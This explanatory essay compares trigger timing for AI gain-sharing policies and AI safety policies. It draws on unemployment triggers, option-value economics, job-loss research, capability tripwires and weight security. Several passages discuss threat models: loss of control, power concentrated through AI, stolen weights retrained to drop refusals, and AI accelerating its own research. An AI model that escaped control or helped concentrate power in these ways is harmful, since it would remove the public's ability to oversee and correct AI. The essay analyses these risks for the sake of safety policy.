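# Why policies for sharing AI's gains and policies for AI safety need different trigger timing

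## Policy triggers and the argument about their timing

A policy trigger is a rule that starts a policy when a measured quantity crosses a set value. Governments have used such rules for decades. In the United States, people who lose their jobs can draw unemployment benefits for an extra 13 or 20 weeks once their state's unemployment rate passes a level set by law, as *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* explains. Since late 2023, AI companies have written similar rules for their own products, using tests for dangerous abilities instead of the unemployment rate.

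In 2026, triggers became more common in American proposals about AI and jobs. In February, Senator Brian Schatz was working on a bill that would start a government-wide response if unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April, includes cash support, training and wage insurance that would expand automatically once disruption from AI passed defined thresholds. Later that month, Alex Bores, a Democratic House candidate from New York, proposed an "AI dividend", which Axios covered in *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), published in June, includes measures graded by the unemployment rate.

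All of these plans deal with money, while the AI companies' own rules deal with dangers such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that escape human control. Both postpone action until some evidence arrives, and it is not obvious that the same wait is safe in both cases.

### How a trigger works

*Economic Downturns* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes a trigger as a set of rules fixed in advance. The rules start or expand aid when an economic indicator reaches a threshold and end it when conditions no longer call for it. In Schatz's plan, the indicator is the unemployment rate, the threshold is 5.5% for two quarters, and the response is a requirement that regulators, policymakers and federal grant and loan programs prioritize employment in their decisions. The two-quarter condition guards against reacting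 to a blip in the data, but it also delays the response by half a year.

A policy response can increase gradually instead of starting all at once. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in the House on August 6, would tax large AI companies from the start and raise the rate as unemployment climbs. While unemployment is at 5% or less, a company would pay 2% of the value of the tokens it sells or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Tokens are the small units of text or other data that AI models process.

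A trigger's indicator should move with the problem and stay still otherwise. In *Automatic Stabilizers in a Low-Rate Environment*, Blanchard and Summers (2020) asked whether anti-recession measures should respond to output or to unemployment. They separated temporary shocks from shocks that permanently change output. At a two-year horizon, the temporary shocks accounted for 53 to 81% of the variance in unemployment but only 11 to 25% of the variance in output. They chose unemployment because an output trigger would often react to lasting changes in what the economy can produce, rather than to slumps.

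Their reasoning concerns recessions, but AI could instead cause a lasting fall in the demand for workers while output grows, and an output trigger might then never fire. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also focuses on unemployment, but because of this second scenario. If growth and joblessness accelerate together, it treats high unemployment as the strongest single sign that much of society is missing the gains.

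A policy with a low trigger threshold will sometimes start when it isn't needed, and one with a high threshold will sometimes start too late. Better data can reduce both errors, but with a given indicator, lawmakers can only reduce one by increasing the other. The right threshold depends on which error would do more harm, and the harm from a late start differs from policy to policy.

### Three delays

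Even a well-chosen trigger leads to a late response, partly because measurement takes time. Statistical agencies have to collect and publish figures, which they often revise, and a turning point in the economy is hard to recognize as it happens. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, notes that the peak before the Great Recession was officially announced a year after it occurred, when the slump was well under way.

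Policymakers must then decide what to do, and the time this takes varies a great deal. Blanchard and Summers show that in the slump that began in 1990, new fiscal measures played a limited part and became supportive rather late. In 2008 and 2009, the government moved fast because it feared a depression. A trigger is meant mainly to shorten this delay. The legislature debates the response in advance, so the law already specifies what to do when the data come in.

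Even after a decision, a measure takes time to work (the effect delay). Anthropic notes that during the pandemic, many American states ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems and took months to implement emergency extensions. Some measures are slow by nature. In the simulation that Blanchard and Summers used, a sustained cut of one percentage point in the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate raised output by a steadily growing amount that reached 1.9% after 16 quarters. A measure's lead time is the time from when its trigger fires until the measure is fully in effect.

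A little notation shows what these delays demand. Suppose the world crosses the threshold at time *c*, measurement takes *m*, and the response has a lead time of *L*. The policy is then fully working at

*c* + *m* + *L*.

If the policy exists to prevent a harm that would otherwise strike at time *h*, it succeeds only when

*c* + *m* + *L* ≤ *h*.

With six months of measurement and eighteen months of lead time, the threshold has to be crossed at least two years before the harm. Nobody knows in advance when the harm will occur, so a prudent designer adds a margin. A policy that compensates people for harm already done can start after the harm occurs, though people may suffer until it does.

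### Two kinds of policy

That difference separates two kinds of AI policy. A distributive policy moves income or ownership from those who gain from AI to others, through taxes, benefits, funds or shares. Casar's bill is distributive because its tax on AI companies would pay for a Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, and child and elder care.

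A safety policy aims to prevent severe harm from AI systems, whether people misuse them or lose control of them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes how OpenAI applied one in April 2026. Its model GPT-5.5 completed a demanding test of cyberattack skill in two of ten attempts. OpenAI rated the model "High", a level it had defined beforehand, and the rating triggered safeguards on the model's release and a trusted access program. The same month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed that test six times in ten. This triggered nothing in Anthropic's safety policy, called its scaling policy, because the policy had no threshold for cyber ability. Any precautions Anthropic took with the model's cyber skills were at its own discretion.

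OpenAI's rule used a capability trigger, which depends on what an AI system can do or what forecasters expect it to do. Developers and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* call such rules if-then commitments. Schatz's bill and Casar's use economic triggers, which depend on statistics such as unemployment, wages or the labor share, the part of national income paid for work. Distributive policies tend to use economic triggers and safety policies tend to use capability triggers, but they don't have to. A legislature could, for example, start a wealth fund when a model passes some test. The two kinds of policy can also overlap. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores proposes spending part of the AI dividend's revenue on public infrastructure for governing AI safely.

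### Why agree in advance

The main attraction of a trigger is political, because people who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do if a particular future arrives. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, makes this case for safety rules. Someone who expects dangerous models soon will expect the rule to require serious precautions soon, while someone who expects them in the distant future, or never, will expect it to require little more than some testing. Both can agree to the rule without first settling when or whether dangerous models will arrive.

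Supporters of economic triggers reason the same way. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, the computer scientist Serena Booth says that if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs, the tax will raise little revenue. Bores compares the dividend to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* describes the problem both are addressing, which is that overreacting to fears of job loss could waste resources, while preparing too little could leave workers without support. A policy that grows with the measured damage seems to avoid both risks.

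A known threshold also gives agencies and companies something to prepare for, and it keeps the timing from depending on who holds office that year. Bores wants "real-world conditions, not political discretion" to determine when the dividend starts. But triggers are less flexible. GAO observes that lawmakers who act case by case can fit their help to the circumstances, whereas the designers of a trigger must guess those circumstances beforehand and then rely on an indicator that may measure current conditions poorly.

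A trigger is also a promise, made today, about what someone else will pay or do later. It works only if, when that time comes, the people who owe have a reason to keep the promise or others can make them keep it. Policymakers can assume this for a recession measure, because the same voters, employers and tax offices will be there next year. The dispute over AI is whether that assumption will still hold.

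### The argument

It has four premises.

1. Later payments can largely make good the income that people lose to AI.
2. Nothing can make good a catastrophe afterwards, and the safeguards against one take time to build.
3. Making good lost income later requires that the public can still compel payment when the trigger fires.
4. AI may weaken that power before economic statistics move.

Safety triggers must therefore fire early, while distributive triggers may fire late only if the public keeps its bargaining power or has secured its claim to AI's gains beforehand.

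This argument draws on work on irreversible harm, AI companies' safety rules, labor statistics, political bargaining and taxation. No single author states all of it, and people in these fields do not often write with one another in mind.

Premises 1 and 2 alone would imply that safety policies should trigger early and compensation policies late. Premise 1 concerns what money can do after the fact. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) comes closest to addressing this. It starts with an economy without intervention and models how several proposals would affect inequality in three increasingly automated scenarios: AI is only a tool people use, AI fully automates some essential tasks, and AI automates all of them. Whether redistribution could narrow the gap in each scenario is an economic question, separate from premise 3, which concerns whether anyone could still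 insist on redistribution.

Premise 2 combines a claim about harm with a claim about timing. Karnofsky makes the timing claim, warning that dangerous abilities could emerge quickly while key precautions take a long time to develop. In the notation above, *L* is large and *h* may come soon after *c*. One remedy is to set the threshold below the dangerous ability, so that the rule takes effect when tests suggest the ability is near. Karnofsky calls the gap between the threshold and the ability a "buffer".

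Premise 3 introduces bargaining power, a group's ability to make others worse off if they refuse its demands. Ordinary people have two economic sources of it. Labor leverage comes from their ability to withhold work that is expensive to replace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) mentions this leverage and suggests giving each citizen control over a portion of computing power as a substitute. Tax leverage comes from the state's need for revenue from the people it governs. People also have the vote, which works differently from both.

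With premise 3 in place, distributive policy acquires a deadline of its own. Let *q* be the time after which the public can no longer compel payment. This is a point of no return: people can do little to change the outcome from then on, even if the worst of it comes later. A distributive trigger can miss *h* and still do its work, but it needs

*c* + *m* + *L* ≤ *q*.

Meeting that deadline may not be enough, since a government that has started paying can stop. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) says that a basic income needs "perpetual political will", whereas a transfer of capital creates lasting property rights. The conclusion's last clause, about securing the claim beforehand, refers to arrangements like the capital transfer, in which people hold a legal right before they need the money.

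According to premise 4, *q* may arrive before the indicator reaches its threshold. People could already be losing the power to demand a share while unemployment stood at 5%, and by the time it reached 10% and the trigger fired, nobody would have to honor it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make a similar argument in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They fear that states that live on taxes from AI capital will lose their reason to look after citizens, much as some oil states have, and they want the tax passed before that happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that compensation could itself speed up citizens' loss of power, because those who depend on state support instead of paying taxes lose a historic means of holding governments to account.

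Premises 3 and 4 are the most disputed. A critic of premise 3 can say that payment need not be compelled, since those who would pay have offered. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Senator Bernie Sanders that the public should have a stake in AI companies. Against premise 4, *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, says that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. On that view, *q* is far off and a late trigger does no lasting damage.

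Premise 4 claims that the public will lose power before the labor share and the unemployment rate change enough to warn of it. People can expect the public to lose power without accepting this order. If the state stops needing its taxpayers only after most of them have stopped earning, both measures will have changed well before the loss. The loss could come first if, for instance, employers who could replace their workers no longer had to give in to their demands, even while everyone was still at work.

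## Which losses can be made good later

A loss is compensable if a later payment could leave the person who suffered it no worse off than if it had never happened. It is irreversible if nobody can later restore the earlier state of affairs. A loss can be both. For example, nobody can restore a felled oak, but a payment may fully compensate its owner. The losses that matter most for the timing of a policy are irreversible and not compensable. These include catastrophe, by premise 2, but not income lost to AI, by premise 1.

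Lost income is the easy case, at least on paper. Suppose a worker loses $20,000 at the end of each of years 1 to 3, and the government pays nothing until the end of year 4. With interest at 4%, full repayment costs

20,000 × (1.04³ + 1.04² + 1.04) = $64,929.

The delay adds $4,929 to the $60,000 of lost pay. If the government waited until the end of year 10, the bill would be $82,156. The amount keeps growing, but a large enough payment could still cover the loss at any date. This assumes that the worker could borrow at 4% in the meantime. Someone who relied on a credit card at 20% would need $87,360 at the end of year 4, and someone who couldn't borrow at all might have lost a home by then.

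No such sum exists for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity. The dead cannot receive a payment, and the governments and companies that owed it might not survive to make it. Smaller disasters can be partly compensated. If a cyberattack shut down a power grid for a week, insurers and governments could pay for most of the damage, though not for the deaths. Premise 2 is therefore strongest for the worst outcomes and weaker for some of the other harms that AI companies' safety rules cover.

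### Keeping a choice open

In the 1970s, economists worked out how irreversibility should affect a decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both found that a planner will choose the irreversible option too often if they replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and then pick the option with the larger total. This holds even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

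A forest example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, shows why. Farmland has a known value, but the forest's value will only become clear in the second of two periods. If the planner keeps the forest for now, the total benefits over both periods are as follows.

| Choice in the second period | Forest proves very valuable | Forest proves less valuable |
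|---|---|---|
| Keep the forest | 320 | 60 |
| Clear it for farming | 140 | 140 |

In an illustrative case, the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest immediately is worth 200. Keeping it forever is worth 190 on average, so a planner who must make a permanent choice today will clear it. But a planner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable (320) and clear it if it doesn't (140), for an average of 230. Waiting is therefore the best choice, but a planner who compares only the two permanent options will overlook it.

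Let *K* be the total from keeping the forest and *C* the total from clearing it later. The value of the open choice, which economists call option value or quasi-option value, is then

E[max(*K*, *C*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*C*]) = 230 − 190 = 40,

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this quantity is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as someone who chooses before.

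The result depends on learning. The OECD chapter notes that delay gains nothing if nobody will know more next year than today. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. AI only partly fits that assumption. Researchers can study today's models while they delay building stronger ones, but some facts about a stronger model may emerge only after somebody builds it.

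### What waiting costs

Fisher also proves that the forest problem has the same mathematical form as a company's decision to sink money into a factory before it knows the price of its product. The option-value argument therefore applies to money as well as forests, and opponents of a safety rule can use it too. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate policy, where warming may be permanent but governments also can't recover the money they spend on preventing it. CGO's *Regulatory real options*, from a research center at Utah State University, observes that governments rarely repeal regulations, and it treats the decision to regulate as an investment that can be worth postponing.

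The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much stronger version of this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes, and that AI far more capable than humans might prevent most of those deaths. For someone who dies during a delay, the loss is as irreversible as any loss from AI.

Bostrom's simplest calculation puts the average remaining life of people now alive at 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years if its launch succeeds. If a failed launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of failure is below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on how many years success would add. If success raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

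Society can delay launch while safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to a particular level. That level is the yearly death rate that success would remove, divided by the sum of today's death rate and the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the level is about 19%. The best wait is then a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and about eight months if it starts at 20%. If safety work halved the risk every year, the level would be about 3%.

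Many readers will find a threshold of 19% reckless, largely because Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom leaves that loss for future work, but notes that counting it can justify even very long delays if they reduce the risk of extinction. Better forecasts of AI would not settle this dispute, which is mostly about whose losses count.

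Even on the narrower view, Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which in many of his scenarios means pausing for months or a few years once developers have a system that could be deployed. He expects safety research to move fastest just after that point, since developers can then test the real system. In another version of the model, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is and runs repeated safety tests. The best plan is then to follow a rule instead of setting a date, launching soon if the tests go well and holding back if they don't. Such a rule is very close to a capability trigger.

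Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. A temporary halt could become a permanent ban, and enforcing a halt could require a control apparatus that remained after it was no longer needed. Premise 2 still holds, because money cannot repair a catastrophe, but early restriction can also close off choices. A rule that sets its conditions in advance, including the conditions for lifting it, does less harm if the danger turns out to be small.

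### A model of gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models irreversible harm, learning and the benefits of AI together. In the model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at an unknown time, and some of the sectors that have switched then cannot switch back.

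In a slightly simplified form, a sector should switch when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O* / (*ρ* − *k*) + (*δ* − 1)*N* / (*ρ* − *g*)].

Here *N* and *O* are what the sector produces with the new and old technologies, which grow at the rates *g* and *k*. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, *μ* is the probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, *λ* is the rate at which the disaster arrives in that case, and *η* is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which equals the old output given up plus the damage (*δ* times the new output) minus the new output. The discount rate *ρ* converts future losses into present ones.

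Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, the estimated probability that one will ever happen. In the paper's numerical example, *μ* starts at 20%, and the expected wait for a disaster, if there is going to be one, is 20 years. By Bayes' rule, *μ* falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Sectors should therefore switch gradually, the least dangerous first, and more quickly as confidence grows.

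When the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Damage grows along with the technology, so the loss from being stuck with it grows too. With a 4% discount rate, a permanent loss has a present value of about 71 times its first-year size if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it improves by 3.8%. Delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far ahead. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years at the slower rate of improvement and almost 60 at the faster one.

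Acemoglu and Lensman make clear that those durations are illustrations, and the jump from 71 to 500 shows how sensitive they are when growth is close to the discount rate. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. If people could learn only by using it, trying it in a few sectors would be worth more and general waiting would be worth less. Where damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, the paradox disappears, and faster improvement justifies faster adoption. Regulation that can reliably prevent misuse also justifies faster adoption.

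The model matters to the timing argument mainly because it supports caution without assuming an infinite loss or risk aversion. Waiting is still worthwhile because some of the damage would be permanent. Private firms bear only part of that damage, so they adopt the technology too quickly. One remedy in the model is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let other sectors use it freely. Unlike a trigger, which leaves the technology unrestricted until a warning appears, this restriction applies from the start and is lifted after a safe record.

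Acemoglu and Lensman include mass unemployment among the possible damages, along with cyberattacks and disinformation. Their reasoning applies to any harm that is hard to reverse, including harm that a distributive policy is meant to repair.

### What job loss leaves behind

In the repayment example, the unemployed worker missed three paychecks and then life went on as before. Research on mass layoffs has found larger and longer-lasting losses. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who had held a job for at least three years and lost it when a larger employer cut its workforce by 30% or more. They added up the earnings these men lost over the next 20 years, discounted at 5% a year. The total was 1.4 years of previous earnings for men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below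 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%.

For a man who had earned $50,000 a year, that is a loss of $70,000 in good times and $140,000 in bad ones. A payment could cover it, but the extra 13 or 20 weeks of benefits that American states offer in a downturn would cover far less. A policy triggered by 10% unemployment starts to help only when each lost job is already at its most expensive. The study does not show that earlier payments would have made those losses smaller, since a weak economy may hurt careers whatever the government does.

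These figures describe serious cases. Davis and von Wachter stress that many job losses, perhaps most, involve little hardship, in an economy with about 9 million layoffs in a typical quarter. Their subjects were men aged 50 or younger with steady jobs at larger firms, who had more to lose than most. These men's losses would be a fair guide to AI's effects if it mainly displaced people with long experience in a particular profession, but a poor guide if it mainly kept young people from being hired.

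Money is also only part of the loss. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the earnings records of Pennsylvania workers in the 1970s and 1980s to death records for 1980 to 2006. Among men who had been with their employer for a long time, death rates in the year after a job loss were 50 to 100% higher than otherwise expected. At those rates, a man with a 0.5% chance of dying that year would instead have a 0.75 to 1% chance. The effect shrank quickly, but the yearly risk was still 10 to 15% higher 20 years later.

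Unhealthy workers may be more likely to lose their jobs, which could produce such a pattern even if job loss had no effect. Focusing on mass layoffs reduces this problem, because an employer that dismisses a large share of its staff has less room to single out the sick. Sullivan and von Wachter also found that workers with larger earnings losses tended to have larger increases in mortality. In an earlier version of the study, *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes* (2007), they concluded that lower and less stable earnings might explain an important part of the effect. If so, payments might prevent some of the deaths, but only if they came promptly.

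Job loss also harms workers' families. More than 8 million Americans lost their jobs in the Great Recession. The economist Ann Huff Stevens lists divorce, lower fertility, and worse health and schooling for the children of displaced workers among the known consequences of such losses. Money paid after those children have grown up does not undo the harm to their schooling.

Premise 1 therefore holds for income, but only partly for the other things people lose with their jobs. Late payments can never fully repair the harm to people who die or whose families break up while they wait. The contrast with catastrophe is narrower as a result, but it still holds. When support comes late, some people are permanently harmed, but society can still correct its policy and help everyone else. After a catastrophe on the scale that premise 2 describes, there may be nobody left to make corrections.

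### Losses that prevent their own repair

That narrower contrast assumes that a society with a bad distribution of wealth can still change it. Extreme concentration might remove this ability. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which governments, desperate for growth, give AI companies separate, lenient rules. The companies absorb large parts of the economy, such as energy and logistics, and then merge with the security state. They can punish a country or a rival firm by cutting off its access to AI. Once AI and robots supply labor and military strength, those in charge no longer depend on the rest of the population and have no incentive to support a basic income.

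A later government could reverse a concentration of wealth by taxing it, because the money still exists. The concentration becomes irreversible when the wealth turns into control over the government, the army or something that everyone needs, because those who lost out then need the winners' consent to undo the loss. At that point nobody can collect the $64,929 in the repayment example, even though the calculation is still correct.

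Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, calls his scenario a tail risk and doesn't predict it. Part of it depends on whether competitors can catch up cheaply with the leading AI companies. He also describes a precedent that points the other way. After the upheaval of the industrial revolution, advanced economies eventually shared the gains by building welfare states, because those in power feared a socialist revolution.

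Even as a remote possibility, the scenario affects how policies should be sorted. They should be sorted by the kind of loss they address, because that determines how late they can safely start. Carvalho's main remedy, competition policy, has to work before the concentration of economic power is complete, so its deadline resembles that of a safety policy. Someone who sorts policies by label will group measures against such concentration with the distributive policies and wrongly conclude that they can wait.

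### Slowing the rollout

Some measures address both kinds of loss. Anthropic says that if disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt, which it associates with roughly 10% unemployment, it would support government regulations and incentives for firms that "manage the pace of displacement". The rules would have to apply to every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors. In support, Anthropic cites economic theory that favors steering or sequencing a technology's rollout when the disruption is large and the tools for redistribution are imperfect. The evidence on job loss supports this, because a worker who keeps a job for two more years avoids harms that a later payment would repair poorly.

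Slower rollout also gives people time to discover dangers before too many sectors can no longer turn back, which is the benefit in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The two aims can overlap unintentionally. Bostrom observes that taxes on data centers, or employment laws that make layoffs harder, would probably slow AI progress somewhat even if legislators adopted them for other reasons. He thinks legislators should weigh that effect too, and that it could be a drawback.

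The overlap is incomplete, because a limit on layoffs restrains employers who use AI but leaves developers free to train more capable systems. Anthropic's unemployment threshold is also distributive. By the time unemployment reached 10%, many firms would have reorganized around AI and found it hard to go back. A dangerous model could have appeared while unemployment was still at 5%. If a pacing rule is also meant to guard against catastrophe, it needs a capability trigger too.

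## Why safeguards must be working before the capability exists

A capability trigger prevents harm only if it leaves enough time to finish the safeguards. The timing condition is *c* + *m* + *L* ≤ *h*, where *m* is the measurement delay and *L* is the lead time. For a safety policy, it is prudent to set *h* to the day the dangerous capability arrives, because someone could misuse it immediately and no later payment would repair the worst harm. The trigger must therefore fire at least *L* before that day.

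### How low to set the threshold

Suppose that AI's measured ability at some dangerous kind of task doubles every *d* months and becomes dangerous at level *D*. A trigger that leaves *L* months for the safeguards must sit at

*D* / 2^(*L*/*d*).

Suppose models become dangerous once they can complete tasks that would take a human expert 64 hours, and safeguards take 12 months to develop. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4 months, it will double three times while people work on the safeguards, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of the dangerous level, or 8-hour tasks. If it doubles every 2 months, the trigger must be set at one sixty-fourth of that level, or one-hour tasks, which few people would find alarming.

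The table gives the trigger's level as a share of the dangerous level.

| Time needed after the trigger fires | Ability doubles every 4 months | Ability doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 12 months | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 36 months | 1/512 | 1/262,144 |

The bottom row adds the time needed to pass a law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, warns that legislation could take another 24 months if lawmakers start work only after a model crosses a threshold. Adding 12 months for the safeguards themselves brings the total to 36. To give that much warning, a test would have to detect one five-hundredth of a dangerous ability, and it would probably flag almost every model. The law therefore has to exist before the trigger fires.

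A designer who misjudges the doubling time can set the trigger too late or too early. If the trigger is set at one eighth of the dangerous level but ability doubles every 2 months, the danger arrives 6 months after the trigger fires, and safeguards that take a year to build come 6 months late. If the trigger is set at one sixty-fourth but ability doubles every 4 months, the same safeguards are ready a year early. Triggering too early costs money and may delay useful products, while triggering too late leaves a dangerous model unguarded for half a year.

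Real abilities grow less smoothly than this. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a model that fails at one of them may fail at the whole task. Scores on the whole task can therefore stay near zero for years and then jump. Testing the steps separately gives more warning, but someone must first identify them.

Besides lowering the threshold, developers can meet the condition by preparing the slowest safeguards in advance, which shortens *L*, or by stopping work on more capable models, which postpones *h*.

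### If-then commitments

The best-known design for safety triggers is the if-then commitment. A developer names a dangerous capability, called a tripwire, and the safeguards that must be in place once a model has it. The developer promises to delay releasing the model or developing it further if those safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky helped develop the design in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and published a detailed account in 2024. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

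Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a malicious person through producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if it would give this person a substantial chance of success (for instance, more than 10%). The developer may then release it only in ways that reliably keep determined users from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer who can't do both should not keep the model.

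Nobody can test for this capability directly, because that would require people to make and release real weapons. Researchers can have volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these studies are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were much easier, such as asking a model questions about biology. A model that does badly on those is probably far from the tripwire, but a good score is only weak evidence that a model has reached it.

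Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In one such test, a model would guide an amateur through an entire task that is safe but as hard as making such a weapon. If the model succeeds, its developer should assume that it may well have the dangerous capability, since no harder practical test could show otherwise. If the developer only then starts a 12-month safety project, the project will finish about 12 months too late. A limit eval is therefore more useful as a standard for designing easier tests, which models will pass earlier, than as the trigger for starting safety work.

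Karnofsky reserves tripwires for severe threats that are hard to guard against. His rough standard is a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Large-scale fraud may not qualify even if AI makes it much easier, because banks would notice the first incidents and improve their fraud detection, possibly before losses became very large. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, he sees no need for a tripwire, because developers can adopt it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible.

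### Keeping model weights from thieves

Protection against theft is the standard example of a safeguard that is slow to build. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. A thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so even perfect safety training doesn't protect against misuse once the weights have leaked. The developer has no way to recall stolen weights, although it can fix a faulty filter on its own service.

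The risk of theft starts earlier than the risk from public use. A model is worth stealing as soon as it exists, even if the developer plans to spend months testing it before release. Security has to be ready when the developer first stores a dangerous model, so a trigger tied to the release date would be too late.

Strong security takes a long time to build because it consists of many separate practices, and a single weak one can undo the rest. Many developers use a scale of security levels from the research organization RAND. METR's policy director explains in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) that the third level should stop hacking groups that don't work for a government. Higher levels are meant to hold off states, but experts disagree about how far that is possible, so nobody can reliably estimate *L* for the most dangerous models.

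The work can also require everyone at a small company. Some developers reach the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees, and one person told Painter that meeting the requirements might mean halting all research and assigning the whole team to security. If the trigger fires early, such a firm can spread the work over several years. Painter has seen if-then commitments lead companies to hire more security and safety staff, because managers realize that missing safeguards could delay their next model.

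### Warning margins in practice

Since nobody knows *L* or *d* precisely, a sensible rule triggers early enough to leave a margin. Companies have built in this margin in different ways. In 2024, Google DeepMind planned to halt development or deployment if a model reached a test threshold before the safeguards were ready. It could instead add protocols such as more precise early-warning tests. Better tests can show that a model is still safe, but the developer uses up the margin by continuing to work in the meantime.

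*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that these policies should use "precursory capabilities" as thresholds, meaning the component skills a model would need before it could do something highly dangerous. Pistillo, of the safety group Apollo Research, wants standards bodies to agree on a common list, in part because the companies' own thresholds are vague. For example, OpenAI's framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which careful readers could apply differently. When a threshold is this vague, nobody can tell how far below the danger it lies.

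Lawmakers have mostly let companies set the numbers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to write safety commitments and keep them, without dictating their content. According to Pistillo, the second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI went further on timing. It called for developers' best estimates of when each major risk would arise, including ranges or probabilities. A regulator could compare those dates with the lead times of the safeguards to check whether a company had started early enough.

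Painter expects margins to become harder to defend as models improve. Developers have mostly argued that their models are safe because they can't do the dangerous thing, and that argument requires tests that the models fail. On one set of METR research tasks designed to take experts eight hours, models in early 2025 already did about as well as people did in their first two hours. Painter suggests that if developers run out of such tests, they may have to base triggers on how people use AI or on reports of incidents. Those signs appear later than test results, so the margin would shrink.

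### Triggers that fire on forecasts

A trigger can fire earlier if it depends on a forecast instead of a test result. The simplest such rule is to start work on safeguards when the chance that the capability will arrive within the next *m* + *L* months exceeds some percentage. This rule doesn't require setting the trigger at a fixed share of the dangerous capability level. If progress speeds up, the predicted arrival date moves closer and the trigger fires sooner.

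Anthropic's safety policy contains such a rule for AI that speeds up AI research. This ability matters because it could make all the others arrive sooner. As Painter points out, if AI systems are automating the research that improves them, a developer can hardly rule out any other danger. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the policy's two alternative conditions. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Under the second, the company must "observe or expect" its rate of progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two did before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that gain, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

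The second condition leaves a margin that the first lacks. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. A company that watched only for full automation could be developing models several times faster than before by the time its trigger fired.

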